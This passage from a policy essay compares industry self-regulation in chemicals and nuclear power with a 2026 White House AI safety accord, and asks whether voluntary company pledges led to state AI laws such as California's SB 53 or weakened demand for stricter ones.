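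Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the programme showed no benefit. They acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and only non-members improved faster after 1990. King and Lenox think the programme may have directed outside pressure at companies that hadn't joined. That is possible, but the government had also begun publishing every factory's emissions in 1989, which put pressure on all companies. Lenox later credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

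Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so differences between members and non-members can reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of joining. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't have affected a plant's pollution in any other way, such as whether the company already belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offsets more than three and a half years of decline.

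The exact figure is uncertain. Long-standing members of a trade association may differ from other companies in ways that affect pollution. An earlier draft also put the increase in air pollution relative to output at 7 to 9%, and the increase appeared in only some versions of the analysis. But the two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found that joining reduced pollution.

The same two economists got a different result for accidents. Their main method suggested that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. The programme may therefore have reduced accidents even though it increased pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution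 falls on the neighbours. A trade association that shares advice can help companies do what already benefits them. AI developers may likewise take more care to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

Responsible Care later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise". This looks like good evidence for the defenders, since the industry strengthened a weak code after it drew criticism.

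But stricter rules did not bring clearly better results. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions remained higher than those of other chemical plants. Outside certification, introduced in 2005, did not change how fast members' emissions fell relative to nonmembers'. The certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can run such a system well while aiming for very modest reductions. The audits in the White House accord could have the same weakness.

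### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success is in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect its members' reactors. The publisher of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the institute's success as "surprising". The book's title refers to the risk that one operator's accident could turn the public and the government against all of them.

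King and Lenox list several ways the institute differed from Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A manager who ignored the institute's advice therefore risked more than embarrassment in front of other managers.

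Insurance may have added to the pressure. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks much better of the institute than of the regulator, writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors also share the cost of a large accident at any one of them, which Devanney calls a "suicide pact". The phrase exaggerates the threat, because in 1979 the act limited each owner's share to $5 million per reactor. The owners probably had more to fear from a government that might close their plants.

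It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the institute, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after the accident. The Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that major safety issues had gone unresolved for years, that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself, and that the commission lacked the resources or commitment to do the job. The institute and the commission still work closely together, and jointly prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international review of nuclear safety. This relationship lets the commission use the institute's expertise, but it could also make the commission slow to criticise.

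### Companies that expect an inspector

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act kept promises to the US government to look for their own violations. From 1993 to 2003, sites were more likely to keep these promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment.

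The finding about threats is probably consistent with the nuclear case, because a company that volunteers before anyone threatens it probably already cares more about the problem. The nuclear regulator also inspected every plant constantly and seldom had to threaten one in particular. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky sums up the research as showing that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than "their shaking fists" in getting companies to follow through. She adds that activists can do some of the watching, as the Midas Project has tried to do with AI developers.

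Short and Toffel also found that sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that factories that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. They found evidence of both effects only at factories with clean records.

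In that programme, officials accepted a promise in place of some government scrutiny. This seems to have done little harm because they relaxed scrutiny mainly where the promise was credible, which they could judge from years of inspection records. No government has comparable records for AI developers, so an official who trusted every signatory of the accord equally might relax scrutiny of a developer whose promise was not credible.

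| | Responsible Care before its reform | Nuclear operators' institute | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 companies by 1996, roughly a tenth of those in the industry | Every American operator | Six companies |
| Who checks them | The companies themselves | Experienced staff from the institute and other plants | An internal team and an auditor that the company chooses |
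| What can happen to a poor performer | Embarrassment in front of other members | The regulator can close the plant | The accord provides no penalty |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by government regulation | Very strong |

King and Lenox concluded in 2000 that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. The evidence on certification suggests that these outsiders should check results as well as paperwork. By these standards, the accord is closer to the old Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute. The accord's small membership is an advantage, but its members compete with each other much harder than the electricity companies did.

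### Does a promise from industry reduce demand for a law?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the critics' fear with experiments that measured how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result is more worrying for activists and officials, since they follow the subject and might have been expected to recognise a weak promise.

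How much this matters depends on how close a law is to passing. If support fell by five percentage points, a proposal with 52% support would lose its majority, but one with 70% would keep it. People in an experiment also hear about a company's promise once, with nobody arguing against it, whereas in politics a campaigner would soon tell them the promise was worthless.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, so a developer that refuses to take part may help sustain demand for law. If all the well-known developers signed a pledge, a senator could plausibly say that the industry had dealt with the problem. While DeepSeek and Mistral remain outside the accord, it is easier to explain why a pledge isn't enough.

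Two other experiments, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, suggest the opposite. They found that when companies announced a change, public support for a law requiring it could go up, though the effect varied with people's politics. A company's decision may show people that a problem is real and that fixing it is affordable.

These results may be compatible. In the work by Malhotra and colleagues, the companies' programmes were much weaker than the laws they displaced, while in the other experiments the law would have required what companies were already doing. A pledge may therefore increase support for a law that matches it and reduce support for a stricter one. No experiment cited here tests this on AI, but if true, it would explain much about the laws that have passed.

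### How company promises became state law

One reason California passed its AI law, SB 53, was that developers had followed their voluntary commitments unevenly. The first company safety frameworks appeared in 2023, and companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to publish one by a deadline. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of July 2025, the state senator Scott Wiener said that his bill would codify the voluntary commitments and give developers a level playing field. In the final act, the legislature found that major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully.

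Several promises now have a close counterpart in state law:

| Promise | How companies first made it | What state law now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Set danger thresholds | Seoul: say which risks would be intolerable | California: describe the thresholds in a published framework, and follow the framework |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House, 2023, and Seoul | California: describe in the framework how the company protects them |
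| Use outside evaluators | Seoul: consider evaluations by independent parties, where appropriate | California: describe how the company uses them. Illinois: have a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Tell the public what a model can do | White House, 2023 | California: publish a transparency report for each new model |
| Share information about risks | White House, 2023 | California: report serious incidents within 15 days. New York: within 72 hours |
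| Stop if the risk stays too high | Seoul | None of the three states requires this |

The row on outside evaluators is the clearest example of a voluntary norm becoming a legal requirement. In Seoul the companies agreed to consider independent evaluation, California then required them to explain what they do about it, and Illinois will require them to be audited. Ziosi and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois, so Illinois has gone further partly because California acted first.

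The promise to stop has been the least successful at becoming law. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, agreed with the governor, follows California's law and omits the ban. California enforces a promise to stop only while a developer keeps it in its own framework. This pattern fits the idea that pledges help to pass laws that require what companies already do.

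In Europe, by contrast, the law came before the voluntary code. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced the Seoul commitments, so those commitments can't have led to the act. The act's voluntary code followed more than a year later and drew on developers' own frameworks. Europe also kept more of the promise to stop. Companies that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market whether or not its developer signed. Because the law was already in place, negotiators could ask for more than companies had volunteered.

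### From a pledge to an executive order and back

In federal policy, by contrast, part of a voluntary pledge became a duty unusually quickly. On 30 October 2023, just over three months after the first White House pledges, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, their safety test results and how they protected the weights.

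The duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it took effect. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required reports every three months, but hadn't finished it. According to Sanger, the order had also created a small unit in the department to set standards for new models and test them before release. The unit still exists under another name, but Sanger says it plays a minor role and that Britain's equivalent is much larger and more powerful.

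The September 2026 accord returned federal policy to roughly where it was in July 2023. Sanger writes that it "closely echoed" the pledge made then and involved many of the same companies. The accord is more specific about who inside and outside a company should check its work, but models have become much more capable since the pledge.

The reversal reflects the weakness of executive orders more than that of pledges. The 2023 pledges didn't stop the Biden administration from going further. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, while repealing California's law would take a majority in both houses of its legislature and normally the governor's signature. The states also adopted the order's figure of 10^26 operations as the threshold for their own laws, so that part of it survived.

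There are signs that the new pledge could also become binding. According to its text, Congress or regulators may later turn its steps into law. On 9 September 2026, less than three weeks before signing the pledge, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Neither statement is strong evidence, because each left the content of the law open. A company might want national rules to make its competitors more careful, to override stricter state laws, or both. Its position on a particular bill will be more informative.

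### Incidents, elections and lobbying

Pledges and laws may also have a common cause. The accidents at Bhopal and Three Mile Island each led to both industry programmes and new government rules, so a pledge that comes before a law may only be the faster response to the same accident. In AI, the agent incidents of summer 2026 probably help explain both the September accord and California's November proposals for tougher rules. They can't explain SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which governors signed earlier, in September and December 2025.

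The 2024 election explains the end of Biden's order better than any effect of pledges. Republicans promised in their platform to repeal the order, and they won. If Congress passes a federal law in 2027, the Democratic victories of November 2026 may likewise explain it better than the accord does.

The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from the effect of pledges because the same companies do both. In 2024 Wiener sponsored a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it within months of signing the Seoul commitments, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by whether anyone used them in a risky setting. He didn't argue that the companies' pledges had made the bill unnecessary.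 Direct opposition may therefore have done more than the pledges to stop the stricter law, and SB 53 was the bill that could pass afterwards.

Donors now fund several positions on AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes a patchwork of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since signed the accord. Signing is therefore a poor guide to how a developer will lobby, because companies that made the same promises support different kinds of law.

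On balance, the state record supports the defenders' claim that company promises supplied much of the text of the laws and made them easier to pass. It doesn't show that the public got stronger laws than it would otherwise have had. Experiments on environmental policy support the critics' claim that pledges reduce demand for law, but neither the veto of SB 1047 nor the revocation of Biden's order is a good example of this.

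### What the next Congress could show

The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. If it passes a law that requires audits and incident reports but adds nothing beyond what is already in the accord or state law, pledges will appear to have both led to legislation and limited it. A law that let an official block the release of a dangerous model would show that legislators can go beyond that limit. Such a law would be especially good evidence for the defenders if companies that had signed the accord publicly supported that power.

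A bill could fail for reasons that have little to do with the accord, for example if both chambers passed it and Trump vetoed it. The critics would have a much stronger case if members who had backed mandatory audits before September 2026 withdrew their support and cited the accord as the reason, or if committee leaders put off a vote to give the companies time. Hearing records would show this. Lobbying reports would help less, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

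Without waiting for a vote, researchers could repeat the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues with AI as the subject. They would tell a random half of a sample about the accord, then ask everyone whether developers should face mandatory audits. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, they would need about 1,600 people in each half. They should also ask about a stricter measure, such as a power to block releases. If learning about the accord raised support for audits but lowered support for that power, a pledge would help a legislator who wanted to put the accord's own terms into law and hinder one who wanted stricter rules.
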